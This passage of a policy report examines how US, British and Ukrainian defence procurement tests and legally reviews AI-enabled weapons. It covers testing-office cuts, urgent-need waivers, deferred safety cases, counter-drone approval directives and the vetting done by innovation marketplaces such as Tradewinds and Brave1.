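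A different provision matters more for the drone. Before deploying an AI-enabled capability, the military organisation responsible must assess the risks of that particular use and verify that the capability performs well enough. It must then monitor performance continuously. These requirements are binding and cover some of what Lugo and Davis found missing. But the organisation that wants the software also decides what counts as good enough, and a line-by-line code review would not find the tractor problem, which comes from the training data.

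### The cuts to the operational testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Air Force Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*). He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. He also put the office's senior executives on leave and ended all contractor support within seven days (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

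A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) set out what had happened to the office's civilian posts:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
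| Other units (by subtraction) | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **126** | **30** | **45** |

The office had filled only 106 of its original 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so it lost fewer people than posts. It has since recovered somewhat, mostly in space and cyber. The land team, which would normally oversee a system like the Army's drone, has shrunk from 19 posts to five.

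The 37 posts in the table's last line presumably belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that one of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. People working out how to test AI would probably have been in that directorate. The surviving teams may have taken over the work, but they are also short of staff.

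### What GAO observed and what testers fear

Some of the effects described in GAO's audit of 30 June 2026 had already happened. The office had less capacity to oversee tests. Its action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told auditors they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. When the contractor support stopped, the officers lost access to centralised test data for about two months. They also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Rapid capabilities offices run many of these programmes.

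The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts do not account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight, and it is hard to know how many of those decisions a fully staffed office would have made. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that DOT&E kept oversight of live-fire tests for the Army's new rifle, a rapid fielding programme, but dropped oversight of its operational tests.

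Oversight of the middle tier was also limited. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand it, but by February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. The other 95 or so may well have been tested, but DOT&E was not overseeing them.

The most serious warnings are predictions. Action officers told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults nobody has found and written down. They also worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO did not report a case of either. The officers know the work well, but they were describing cuts to their own office. The lack of reported cases is still weak reassurance, because an undocumented fault would not appear in an audit until it had hurt someone.

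The department did not publicly contest the findings. It gave GAO technical comments on a draft, which GAO incorporated where appropriate, and did not immediately answer questions from Breaking Defense. GAO noted that DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry. GAO made no formal recommendations for the department to accept or reject, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes.

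Hegseth defended his reforms more broadly in a November 2025 speech, which Scanlon quotes: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument is that troops are safer if equipment arrives sooner, even if more programmes fail. That is a reasonable trade when a failure wastes money, but when the failure is a fault that testing would have found, the risk moves to the troops and, with a targeting error, to civilians.

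This testing has since become much harder for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter to Hegseth complaining that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Readers now need a department identity card to see them, including reports that had been public for years. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern has some basis, because AI is good at assembling scattered facts. But the law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and the reports were one of the few ways the public could learn that a weapon had failed a test.

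### Immature technology on the middle tier

The problem goes beyond DOT&E's reach, because many middle-tier programmes have little ready to test. GAO's annual assessment found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered. For most equipment, GAO counts a technology as mature once engineers have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment. So at least some essential technology in those 18 programmes had not reached that point when their five-year time limit began.

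Eleven programmes began without identifying their critical technologies. One was the XM30 combat vehicle, for which the Army is buying the Cyclops computer-vision system. The Army identified the XM30's critical technologies only this year, seven years after putting the vehicle on the middle tier, and several were immature.

Department policy allows programmes to enter the pathway with immature technology, although the pathway is not intended for programmes focused mainly on developing technology. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. The pathway worked as intended for the F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

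Late technology leaves less time for testing because tests come near the end of the schedule. An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, found that the testing rules for both the middle tier and the major-weapons pathway largely failed to reflect good commercial practices such as involving testers early. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, the department had acted on none of them by August.

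Slow programmes also put equipment into service before testing is complete. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* began its second deployment in June 2025, but the Navy does not expect to finish the ship's initial operational testing until February 2028, more than ten years after delivery.

### The Army's IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset that shows soldiers maps, night vision and the positions of their comrades. The Army began developing it with Microsoft in 2018 through rapid prototyping and an OTA. In March 2021 it signed a production agreement worth up to nearly $22 billion over ten years. The main operational test did not take place until the following year.

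The Defense Department's inspector general audited the programme in April 2022, shortly before that test. The Army had surveyed soldiers at a series of trials but had not defined how much user acceptance would be enough, so the system could not fail on the survey results, however many soldiers complained. The inspector general warned that the Army might spend up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers did not want to use.

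The operational test largely confirmed the concern. Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea. They also hit fewer targets, and more slowly, than with their existing equipment. DOT&E reported these results, Congress cut funding to buy more headsets, and the Army ordered a redesign.

By June 2026 the programme had gone through three acquisition efforts and cost an estimated $1.8 billion without delivering an operational capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). Nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions will go into storage, though the Army may use some for tests. The Army plans to start again with another rapid prototyping programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

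The test happened early enough to serve as a safety review. Typical users tried the real product before the Army sent it into combat, and the results changed what happened next. But the test came too late to prevent the spending, because the Army had already signed a production agreement and bought thousands of units. An earlier test, with a pass mark agreed in advance, would have been much cheaper.

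However, IVAS is weak evidence about AI. The Army said in 2021 that the headset used machine learning to create realistic training scenes, but it was mainly a display with sensors attached. It failed because of problems with comfort, reliability and usefulness in combat, which are fairly easy to find. If most users feel unwell within hours, a trial with a few dozen soldiers is enough to show it. The same trial might not have revealed that a headset marked one civilian in a hundred as an enemy.

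## What may be waived when a need is declared urgent?

Showing that a drone rarely mistakes tractors for tanks could take 15 weeks on a test range, and a brigade under attack may not be able to wait that long. American and British rules for urgent operational requirements let equipment reach troops before testing is finished or every known fault is fixed, with the expectation that someone will review the equipment again later. These rules do not by themselves waive the legal weapons review.

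### From an American commander's request to fielding

The Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide for procurement staff, says that anyone may submit a joint request but a senior officer, such as a general or admiral, must certify it. A "joint urgent operational need" concerns an operation already under way, and a "joint emergent operational need" concerns one that commanders expect soon. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5000.71* (2022), the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and a panel of senior officials can identify urgent issues themselves.

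Once the Joint Staff has validated a joint need, a small Pentagon office called the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell assigns it to a military service. The service immediately appoints a programme manager and an official who will make the main decisions. The checks then change as follows:

| Step | What officials may shorten or defer | What they must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a solution | A short comparison of options replaces the usual long analysis | Write down the safety risks and set performance levels that testers can measure |
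| Approval to develop | An abbreviated test plan, or just a test approach, replaces the master plan | Get approval for the testing; the operational testing office, DOT&E, approves plans for programmes it oversees |
| Development | Repairs to known faults, including safety faults | Assess performance, safety and, where relevant, lethality |
| Production and fielding | Some tests, if the Secretary agrees | Decide that the system performs satisfactorily; authorise any software to run on military networks |
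| After fielding | User feedback can replace a field test | Assess the system in service and decide whether to keep it |

The decision-maker consults the users, then decides which faults engineers must fix and which risks the troops can accept. Whoever supplies the equipment must tell the troops about its known hazards so they can adapt how they use it. A brigade that knew its drone confused tractors with tanks could keep it away from farms. Troops can adapt only to known faults, however, and the same rules let officials postpone some of the tests that would reveal others. The Defense Acquisition University notes that the Secretary may delay testing for certain programmes until after fielding if it would "unnecessarily impede" deployment.

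Some checks remain slow even for urgent programmes. Programmes under DOT&E oversight must submit their test plans 60 days before testing starts. DOT&E is also supposed to monitor every urgent programme, which is difficult because it has lost most of its staff posts.

The urgent-need instruction, which the Department of the Air Force reissued in December 2025, does not mention the legal weapons review. Other directives still require the review, but a programme manager who read only the instruction would not come across it. The Deputy Secretary's power to waive senior review also comes from a separate document, Directive 3000.09.

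Updates can also use the urgent procedures if they stay within the scope of the original request. Suppose the brigade asked for a drone that could destroy armoured vehicles despite jamming. The update that let the drone pick a different vehicle after losing contact would arguably fit that request, even though it makes the drone an autonomous weapon. An official could correctly decide that the update needed no new requirement but overlook the need for a new review.

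### The British procedure

The National Audit Office's *The Rapid Procurement of Capability to Support Operations* (2004) describes the British process for urgent purchases as it stood after the invasion of Iraq. A purchase qualified only if the equipment could arrive in time to help an operation, and anything that would take more than six months normally went through the ordinary process. Urgent purchases were supposed to get a "comparable amount of scrutiny", only faster. For large operations, most of the money came from a Treasury reserve rather than the defence budget.

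The ministry did do some testing before use. It combined leased Australian minesweeping gear, borrowed Army boats and experimental remote controls to clear mines from shallow waterways in southern Iraq. It showed in Britain that the combination worked, then integrated it in Bahrain before the Royal Navy used it.

More recent British safety rules explicitly allow deferral. The Ministry of Defence's *Chapter 8 DSA 03.OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), which covers munitions, lets people operate a weapon for a trial or an urgent requirement before the full safety risk assessment is complete. The early assessment can cover a limited set of environments. *OME Safety Review Panel (OSRP) Process* (2019), also from the Ministry of Defence, sets out a separate route for urgent purchases through the ministry's munitions safety panel.

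These munitions rules mainly cover the danger explosives pose to people who handle them or stand nearby, so applying them would reveal little about target recognition. Britain's duty to review new weapons under Article 36 still applies.

### How a deferred review is supposed to work

A full safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. *RA1205*, a British rule for military aircraft, requires one because a simple risk assessment can miss how several hazards combine. An interim assessment makes a narrower argument. It might support using a missile from one type of aircraft in hot, dry weather, with other aircraft and winter use to be assessed later.

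Limits of this kind suit conventional equipment fairly well, because a crew can check a thermometer to see whether they are still within the limits. Limits for a recognition model are harder to state. If testers cleared the brigade's drone for open farmland in summer, the clearance might no longer apply once the enemy changed its camouflage or families returned to a village, and no instrument would warn the operator.

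The arrangement also depends on someone finishing the work later. Under the American rules, a service must appoint an official within a year of fielding a system to analyse whether to scrap it, keep it for the current operation or turn it into a regular programme. The one-year deadline covers only the appointment, so the analysis can finish later. Once the official makes a recommendation, the service has four months to record its decision.

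A service that keeps a system for the current operation must renew that decision at least every two years, but it can do so repeatedly. The analysis must consider performance and accident data, but the rules do not require anyone to complete the tests that officials skipped. In a long war, a system could therefore stay in use for many years on its original, partial evidence. The Air Force has tried to narrow this gap by adding continuous monitoring after fielding to its version of the rules.

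### What happened to equipment bought for Iraq and Afghanistan

Britain had a similar one-year rule in 2004. The ministry was supposed to dispose of an urgent purchase or bring it into regular planning when the operation ended or after a year, whichever came first. Support funding normally lasted no more than 12 months, which gave officials a financial reason to decide.

The National Audit Office counted 312 urgent purchases for the preparation and combat phases in Iraq and Afghanistan, with an approved cost of £658 million. By November 2004 the ministry had decided to keep 44 percent of the 194 purchases for Iraq and was considering another 6 percent. Many of the rest were consumables, leases or items that were no longer useful, but some were still in use in Iraq and the ministry had not yet decided what to do with them. The main fighting had ended more than a year earlier, so some of this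 equipment had probably outlasted the limit.

Nobody could easily check whether these systems had received a full assessment, because the ministry did not routinely record which urgent purchases it had accepted into its main programme. A safety official who wanted to find every system still due an assessment would have had to build the list from scratch. Equipment that the ministry kept may well have had its full assessment, so the 44 percent does not measure missed reviews.

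The Iraq purchases seem to have been useful, though the good ratings cover only roughly two-fifths of them. Consolidated results existed for just over half of the purchases. Of those, three quarters were used in the operation, and users rated virtually all of the ones used effective or better.

Deferral worked much as intended for one of the purchases, the Storm Shadow cruise missile. The missile was in its final tests when the ministry approved an early deployment to Iraq, and a programme team was already in place to finish the testing. The ministry expected to accept it fully into service in late 2004, well over a year after the invasion.

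The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly deferring a safety review can go. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had first fitted the refuelling equipment in haste for the Falklands War in 1982, and the Air Force later made it permanent. A full safety case followed only in the 2000s. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that this safety case was very poorly done and should have caught the danger. By the time it was carried out, people had been flying with the equipment for about two decades, and many assumed it was safe.

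The United States had trouble with the same transition. In July 2016 the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition wrote that the department's main acquisition instructions did not explain how quick-reaction equipment becomes a regular programme. The current instruction, first issued in 2019, sets out the choices but leaves the testing gap described above.

### Project Maven's first fielding

Maven, an urgent AI project, began with an April 2017 memorandum from Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, rather than a commander's formal request. Its first software reached intelligence analysts that December and helped them sort drone video in the campaign against Islamic State.

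Few of today's reviews would have applied to Maven. The software labelled objects in video and did not fire weapons, so it probably fell outside both the American legal weapons review and Directive 3000.09. The Defense Department did not adopt its AI ethical principles until 2020. Lawyers may have examined Maven anyway, but officials would not have needed an urgent-need waiver to field it without those reviews.

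Any review in December 2017 would also have examined a tool for analysing video, because operators had not yet used it for targeting. The one-year analysis and the British keep-or-dispose rule might both miss such a change, since they are meant to determine whether a system is worth keeping, and an old system with a new use would probably look like a success.

### The 2026 counter-drone directive

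Counter-drone weapons are a good test of the urgent approach because the threat is immediate and many of the systems use AI to detect or track targets. In August 2025, Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the department's work on small drones. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted his instruction to put "speed over process" and reported that the task force could approve up to $50 million for each development effort. In January 2026, the department's inspector general added to the pressure with an advisory titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026).

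Hegseth then signed a directive on approvals on 28 September 2026, and the department released it on 2 October. As Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported, officials must now treat a delay in approving a counter-drone request as an operational risk. A department summary, reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), describes changes to four kinds of approval:

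| Approval | Change |
|---|---|
| Authority to operate on military networks | A single process, meant to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for tested systems |
| Use of radio frequencies | A review of how to speed up requests |
| Weapons safety | No repeat review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk |
| Legal review | Generally complete within ten days of receiving the necessary information; organisations share finished reviews |

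Officials are also to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. The directive leaves the rules on operating counter-drone systems unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

The legal review is therefore still required, but lawyers have much less time for it. Ten days may be enough for a jammer that resembles one they cleared last month. For a system with a newly trained model, the meaning of "necessary information" matters a great deal, because a lawyer could reasonably say that the ten days do not start until the supplier sends test results for the latest version.

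An official would need some courage to delay or deny a request. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office, and anyone who denies a request must send the task force a written rationale. The summary describes no similar report for an official who approves too quickly. These incentives may be right for a department that has been slow to protect its own bases, but they could make a conscientious reviewer seem obstructive.

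The safety rule is sensible for equipment that doesn't change. For AI, it has the same weakness as Buchan's "material change" test for legal reviews, because somebody may have to test an update to learn whether it needs a review.

Directive 3000.09 exempts many counter-drone weapons from senior review under its exceptions for base defence and jamming, which makes their legal and safety reviews especially important. Speeding up those reviews has consequences for civilians, because an interceptor that misses a drone over an American base may come down on a nearby town.

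Under the first version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, organisations sent completed legal reviews to a deputy general counsel for the programmes of a new unmanned-systems manager. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, had reported the creation of that manager's post in the summer. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, removed references to the deputy general counsel. Organisations now send the reviews to the department's Office of General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

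The correction also deleted a line under which the deputy general counsel would help coordinate "a fielding review". The department may have dropped the review, or only that lawyer's part in it. Vincent received no immediate explanation from the Pentagon and reported no change to the ten-day target or the safety rule. On balance, the correction looks like a change in who handles the paperwork, but it gives a larger role to the task force's own lawyer, and the task force exists to get these systems into use.

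It is too early to know how the directive works in practice. In April the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) announced a review of how the services test, acquire and use counter-drone systems. That review could eventually provide some evidence.

### When is it right to accept the risk?

The best argument for urgent buying is that a review which delays useful equipment also leads to deaths. Peter Luff, then a British defence minister, defended the process by pointing to nearly £350 million of new and upgraded protected vehicles approved through it since May 2010, according to Defence IQ's *UK MoD response to National Audit Office report*. Soldiers waiting for a better-protected vehicle still have to go on patrol, perhaps in a worse one, so it would be odd to refuse them the new vehicle because tests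 of its doors were unfinished.

A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a system saves *b* lives a month and a full review would delay it by *d* months. There is a chance *p* that the system has a serious fault which the review would find. In service, that fault would cost *h* lives a month for the *T* months until somebody fixed it. Fielding the system first costs fewer lives, on average, if:

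*b* × *d* > *p* × *h* × *T*

In a hypothetical case, a system saves two lives a month and its review takes three months, so fielding it before the review saves six lives. The system has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, which would cause 1.5 deaths a month. If a later review finds and fixes the fault after a year, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1.5 × 12, or 3.6 lives, so the commander should take the system now. If nobody reviews the system again for five years, the expected loss is 18 lives and the commander should have waited. The expected loss equals the six lives saved if the fault is fixed after 20 months.

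The case for deferring a review therefore depends heavily on the later review taking place. In practice, this requires a fixed end date for the interim approval, an official who can withdraw the system if the review has not happened by then, and a record of which systems are on interim approval. In 2004, Britain did not routinely keep such a record for the equipment it retained.

AI tends to make *T* longer, because its faults can be hard to see. Soldiers soon notice a vehicle door that jams, but they may never learn that a drone destroyed a tractor instead of a tank, especially if the drone's sensors were the only source of information about the target. Recording what the system attacked and checking a sample afterwards would help reveal such errors. An interim approval should also apply only to a fixed version of the system or require new tests for every release.

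It also matters who bears the risk. The soldiers put at risk by untested armour are usually the ones it protects, and they can be told what is wrong with it. Civilians near a targeting drone get no warning and may get no benefit. Under the American rules for urgent acquisition, programme managers are to weigh the system's safety risks and the danger to the requesting commander if nothing arrives in time, but the rules do not expressly mention civilians. A government also cannot use such a calculation to justify a weapon that the law of war prohibits, however many of its own soldiers the weapon might save.

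On these grounds, the case for speed is strong for a system that jams small drones over a remote base and much weaker for software that selects people as targets.

A need may be declared urgent even though officials saw it coming. The National Audit Office found that about a third of Britain's urgent purchases for Iraq filled gaps that the Ministry of Defence had already identified and chosen not to fund, while just under a quarter filled unforeseen gaps. After cancelling the regular programme in 1997, the ministry bought the same type of data link for some of its tanker aircraft as an urgent requirement three times, first for Kosovo, then for Afghanistan and then for Iraq. Reviewers could have started work on needs like these years before the emergency. Sweden bought urgent equipment through its normal process and gave the work to a dedicated team experienced in buying quickly, which suggests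 that better staffing could save some of the time that an urgent waiver saves.

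## Do innovation marketplaces check what they list?

Innovation marketplaces list products that have already passed an assessment. On the American Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, that assessment satisfies the rules on competition and covers how promising a product looks, but not safety, ethics or law. Ukraine's Brave1 Market reportedly checks for legal compliance too.

### From a video pitch to a purchase on Tradewinds

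The CDAO launched the Tradewinds marketplace in November 2022 for AI, data analysis and other digital products. Tradewinds asks each supplier for a five-minute video. According to its handbook for buyers (Tradewinds, 2023), a panel from industry, universities, government and nonprofit research institutions rates new videos every month, and a government official approves the ratings. Videos rated "awardable" enter the catalogue. Rejected suppliers get feedback and can try again.

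The panel uses these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What earns the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5% | A summary that conveys the product's use and value at once |
| Problem | 10% | A very well-defined problem |
| Description | 10% | A clear account of the product and what sets it apart |
| Value to the department | 30% | A radical improvement that could affect the whole department |
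| Technical viability | 35% | Convincing science, built on technology the department already fields |
| Maturity | 0% | A finished or field-proven product |
| Pitch quality | 10% | Compelling arguments backed by meaningful data |

None of the criteria mentions safety, the law of war or the AI ethical principles, although the CDAO also oversees Responsible AI. A panellist who suspected that a targeting tool confused tractors with tanks might mark down its science, but the scoring guide contains no instruction to check for such errors. Because maturity carries zero weight, the catalogue can list laboratory ideas alongside finished software. That is reasonable for a marketplace that also helps the department find research to fund, but a listing is therefore no evidence that a product works. Tradewinds may have changed the criteria since August 2023.

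A buying office that likes a video can ask the supplier for more information or a demonstration. It then negotiates terms through a contracting office, which may use an OTA, an ordinary contract or another agreement. For a prototype OTA, the handbook tells buyers to check that the price is reasonable, that the right official has approved the award and that the conditions on participation are met. A weapons review would have to fall under the catch-all "project-specific requirements". The recommended contract file includes the date of the panel's assessment and the price analysis, but no test results.

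The handbook's sample agreement is more helpful, because an office that copied it would have to think about testing early. Its first milestone is a test and evaluation plan, due 30 days after the award, with an illustrative payment of $100,000. But the supplier earns that payment by delivering a complete plan on time, and the office must decide what the plan should contain and whether a later milestone pays for the tests.

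By September 2024, Tradewinds (2024) had received 967 submissions and listed 395 products. Thirty-two organisations had made awards worth $200 million in total, with an average administrative lead time of 51 days. Testing the Army's drone in five conditions would take about twice as long, at 15 weeks. A buyer could still test between the award and fielding, so a fast award does not by itself rule out a proper review.

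### How "awardable" can sound like "approved"

"Awardable" means that an office can buy the product without holding another competition. Tradewinds' *Your Marketplace for AI/ML, Digital and Data Analytics Solutions* also uses the word "vetted", which suggests rather more than that. In *I'm Awardable Now What*, an information sheet for suppliers, Tradewinds urges companies to publicise their status on social media and offers wording for the post.

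In April 2025, Systecon North America (2025), which sells software for predicting logistics needs, announced that it had joined a group of companies "pre-approved for Department of Defense contracts". That phrase is fairly harmless when it describes logistics software, but an officer who read it about software that proposes targets could easily assume that somebody had checked the software for that job. There appears to be no public case of an office fielding a product because of this mistake.

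The confusion matters more because most of what Tradewinds lists is software, and software that only proposes targets probably falls outside the American weapons reviews. The panel's rating could once have been the only assessment of such software by anyone other than the buyer and the supplier. The September 2026 software instruction now also requires a risk assessment of the particular use, which a Tradewinds listing does not satisfy.

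### The reported legal review on Brave1

Brave1 began in April 2023 as a state programme that gives developers grants, access to testing facilities and introductions to military users. The market came two years later. *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*, an article in The Cairo Review, reports that Brave1 assesses each project for compliance with Ukrainian law, the law of war and "NATO-compatible standards", and that lawyers, ethicists and cybersecurity advisers take part.

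If that is accurate, Brave1 checks considerably more than Tradewinds does. But the article gives no criteria or procedure, and no example of a product that failed on legal grounds. It refers only to projects and does not mention the market. Goussac and Boulanin, who cite the article, take the review to cover technologies that suppliers market through Brave1 as well as those Brave1 funds, and they found few public details of how the review works.

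By early 2025, Brave1 had evaluated more than 500 proposals and approved funding for more than 70, but the market has more than 1,000 products, which leaves some doubt about how far the review extends. One proposal might cover several products, and Brave1 may have reviewed many more since. Lawyers may also have looked closely at the projects seeking grants and much less closely at everything else.

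Ukraine's government has chosen not to add rules specific to military AI for now. Goussac and Boulanin cite a June 2024 white paper in which the Ministry of Digital Transformation said it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in the defence sector, because innovation had to be rapid. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's new AI centre, told AP in spring 2026 that AI is "about our survival". Survival is a serious reason to avoid new paperwork, but Ukraine is still bound by Article 36 as a party to Additional Protocol I.

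### Certification in ten days

Ukraine's armed forces cannot officially buy a new weapon with state money until it is in the country's supply catalogue. To add it, officials record the manufacturer and specifications, classify the item and give it a NATO number, a process called codification. This used to take several months, but in 2023 and 2024 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence cut the limit to 20 days and then to 10, according to its explainer *Adoption into service, authorization for operational use, and codification of new weapons*. The law firm Sayenko Kharenko reports in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* that since March 2026 manufacturers have no longer needed the state to confirm an urgent need for a product before codification.

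The testing behind the catalogue entry has also changed. In peacetime, a new weapon goes through state trials before the ministry adopts it. The ministry gives the example of a rifle barrel that must withstand 10,000 shots. Testers would fire them at different rates and in heat, cold and dirt. In wartime, the ministry can authorise a new weapon based on the developer's own test results, provided they confirm the stated specifications.

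*Codification of military equipment samples*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists five documents that manufacturers submit: a description, a test programme, a test report, draft technical conditions and information about the design documents. None is a legal opinion, though another office may review the weapon separately. The test report must confirm "each declared characteristic". A drone whose maker declared only range, speed and payload might therefore pass without anyone measuring how often it attacks the wrong vehicle.

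### Ukraine's own account of legal review

In a 2024 report on how it applies the law of war, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote that its Legal Department was reviewing weapons case by case while the ministry drafted formal rules. A commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapon specialist would check each weapon against treaty bans and restrictions, then against general principles of the law of war. The plan did not mention a software expert.

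The ministry expected to adopt the rules by the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether it did. Ukraine's 2026 submission to the United Nations, *Information of Ukraine pursuant to paragraph 12*, lists laws and orders on missing persons, prisoners of war and civil protection, but none on weapons review. The ministry could still have adopted the rules through an internal order that the submission does not list.

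The subject was still open in April 2026, when the International Committee of the Red Cross brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv. *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme, says they discussed how legal review can remain effective when developers update systems continually and many organisations are involved.

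The ministry's 2024 report includes one worked example, a review of three explosive devices for use against infantry, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200. The lawyers concluded that the armed forces could adopt the devices as long as they were remote-controlled and could not take a detonator that the victim sets off. With such a detonator, they would probably have counted as anti-personnel mines, which the Ottawa Convention bans.

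### One assessment, many uses

A lawyer can inspect a detonator, but inspecting an AI product may not reveal the details that matter, such as where a unit will use it, what the unit will ask it to do and which version the unit will install. A marketplace assesses the product before anyone knows these details.

The place alone can make a large difference, even if the software performs exactly as advertised. Suppose a drone's software marks 95 percent of armoured vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 1 percent of civilian vehicles. One brigade uses it near an armoured assault and another uses it well behind the front:

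| Out of 1,000 vehicles | Near the assault | Behind the front |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 900 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 100 | 990 |
| Armoured vehicles marked as targets | 855 | about 10 |
| Civilian vehicles marked as targets | 1 | about 10 |
| Civilian share of everything marked | 0.1% | 51% |

The catalogue could give both brigades the same accurate error rates, and the brigade near the assault could honestly recommend the drone. Yet half of the targets the drone then marked for the brigade behind the front would be civilian. An operator might catch many of these mistakes, but would have less reason to check after reading only good reports.

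Updates add to the problem. If ten brigades buy a drone that the supplier updates every month, one listing could cover up to 120 combinations of brigade and version in a year. Tradewinds partly addresses this by telling suppliers, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that they cannot edit a listed video and must submit a new one for evaluation if they want to include updates or features. But a supplier that retrained its model without changing its video could presumably keep the listing.

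Units also find new uses for software, as they did with Maven. No panel can assess a use that nobody has thought of yet, so someone closer to the purchase or the front line has to notice it.

### Who is responsible when a unit buys directly?

In the United States, the buyer's duties are the same with or without a marketplace. Tradewinds makes the buying organisation responsible for choosing the agreement and its terms, and warns that awards may be subject to further legal requirements. The military service must still arrange the legal review of any weapon it buys. A contracting or agreements officer must also decide the form of the award, so at least one official who is not the user sees the award. That officer will know about prices and competition but may know little about weapons law.

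Article 36 makes the Ukrainian state responsible for the legal review of new weapons, even when a battalion orders its own drones. The battalion's commander is still bound by the law of war when using them. The defence ministry's Legal Department says that it monitors new weapons, but when units buy directly, it could easily learn of a weapon only after the purchase. Codification or the market's listing rules would prevent this if they required the department's lawyers to review every weapon before purchase, but the ministry's public description of codification does not include such a step.

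Dustin Lewis, the Harvard programme's research director, told the Kyiv meeting that people still have to carry out legal obligations when they use AI, and that it is important to spell out how they do so in practice. For a marketplace, that would mean naming who reviews a product and who must be told when it changes.

### Can users find bad products faster than testers?

Supporters of marketplaces could argue that users are the best reviewers because they fly drones in real smoke and jamming, and their lives may depend on the drones working. If brigades rate what they buy in a shared catalogue, all the others can learn of one brigade's bad experience within days, whereas a test report may never leave the office that ordered it.

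This argument is strong for faults that operators can see. Suppose 20 brigades each fly the same type of drone 20 times a day, and it loses control on 1 percent of flights. Together, they would see about four failures on the first day. At a test range with 20 flights a day, the first failure would take five days to appear, on average.

Mistaken targets are different because operators often don't learn of them. Suppose the drone instead attacks the wrong vehicle on 1 percent of flights, and operators notice and report one such mistake in 20. The first report would then take about five days on average, no faster than the test range. By then the brigades would have attacked about 20 wrong vehicles, compared with one mock attack on an empty tractor at the range. User feedback can improve the next review, but because it comes after fielding, it cannot replace a review beforehand.

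Some figures support the case for learning from the battlefield. The Cairo Review reports that Ukrainian engineers have trained AI on more than two million hours of drone footage, a record of real conditions that no test range could match. It also repeats a 2024 Breaking Defense figure that drones with AI engaged targets at three to four times the rate of manually operated ones. That is a large military benefit if the figure is right, but it does not show how many of those engagements were mistakes.

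As described in its 2023 handbook, Tradewinds makes little use of its customers' experience. Buyers must report demonstrations, awards and conversations with suppliers to the marketplace's manager, along with dates and values. They need not report how well the product worked or which version they received.

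## Did the review of autonomous weapons keep pace with Replicator?

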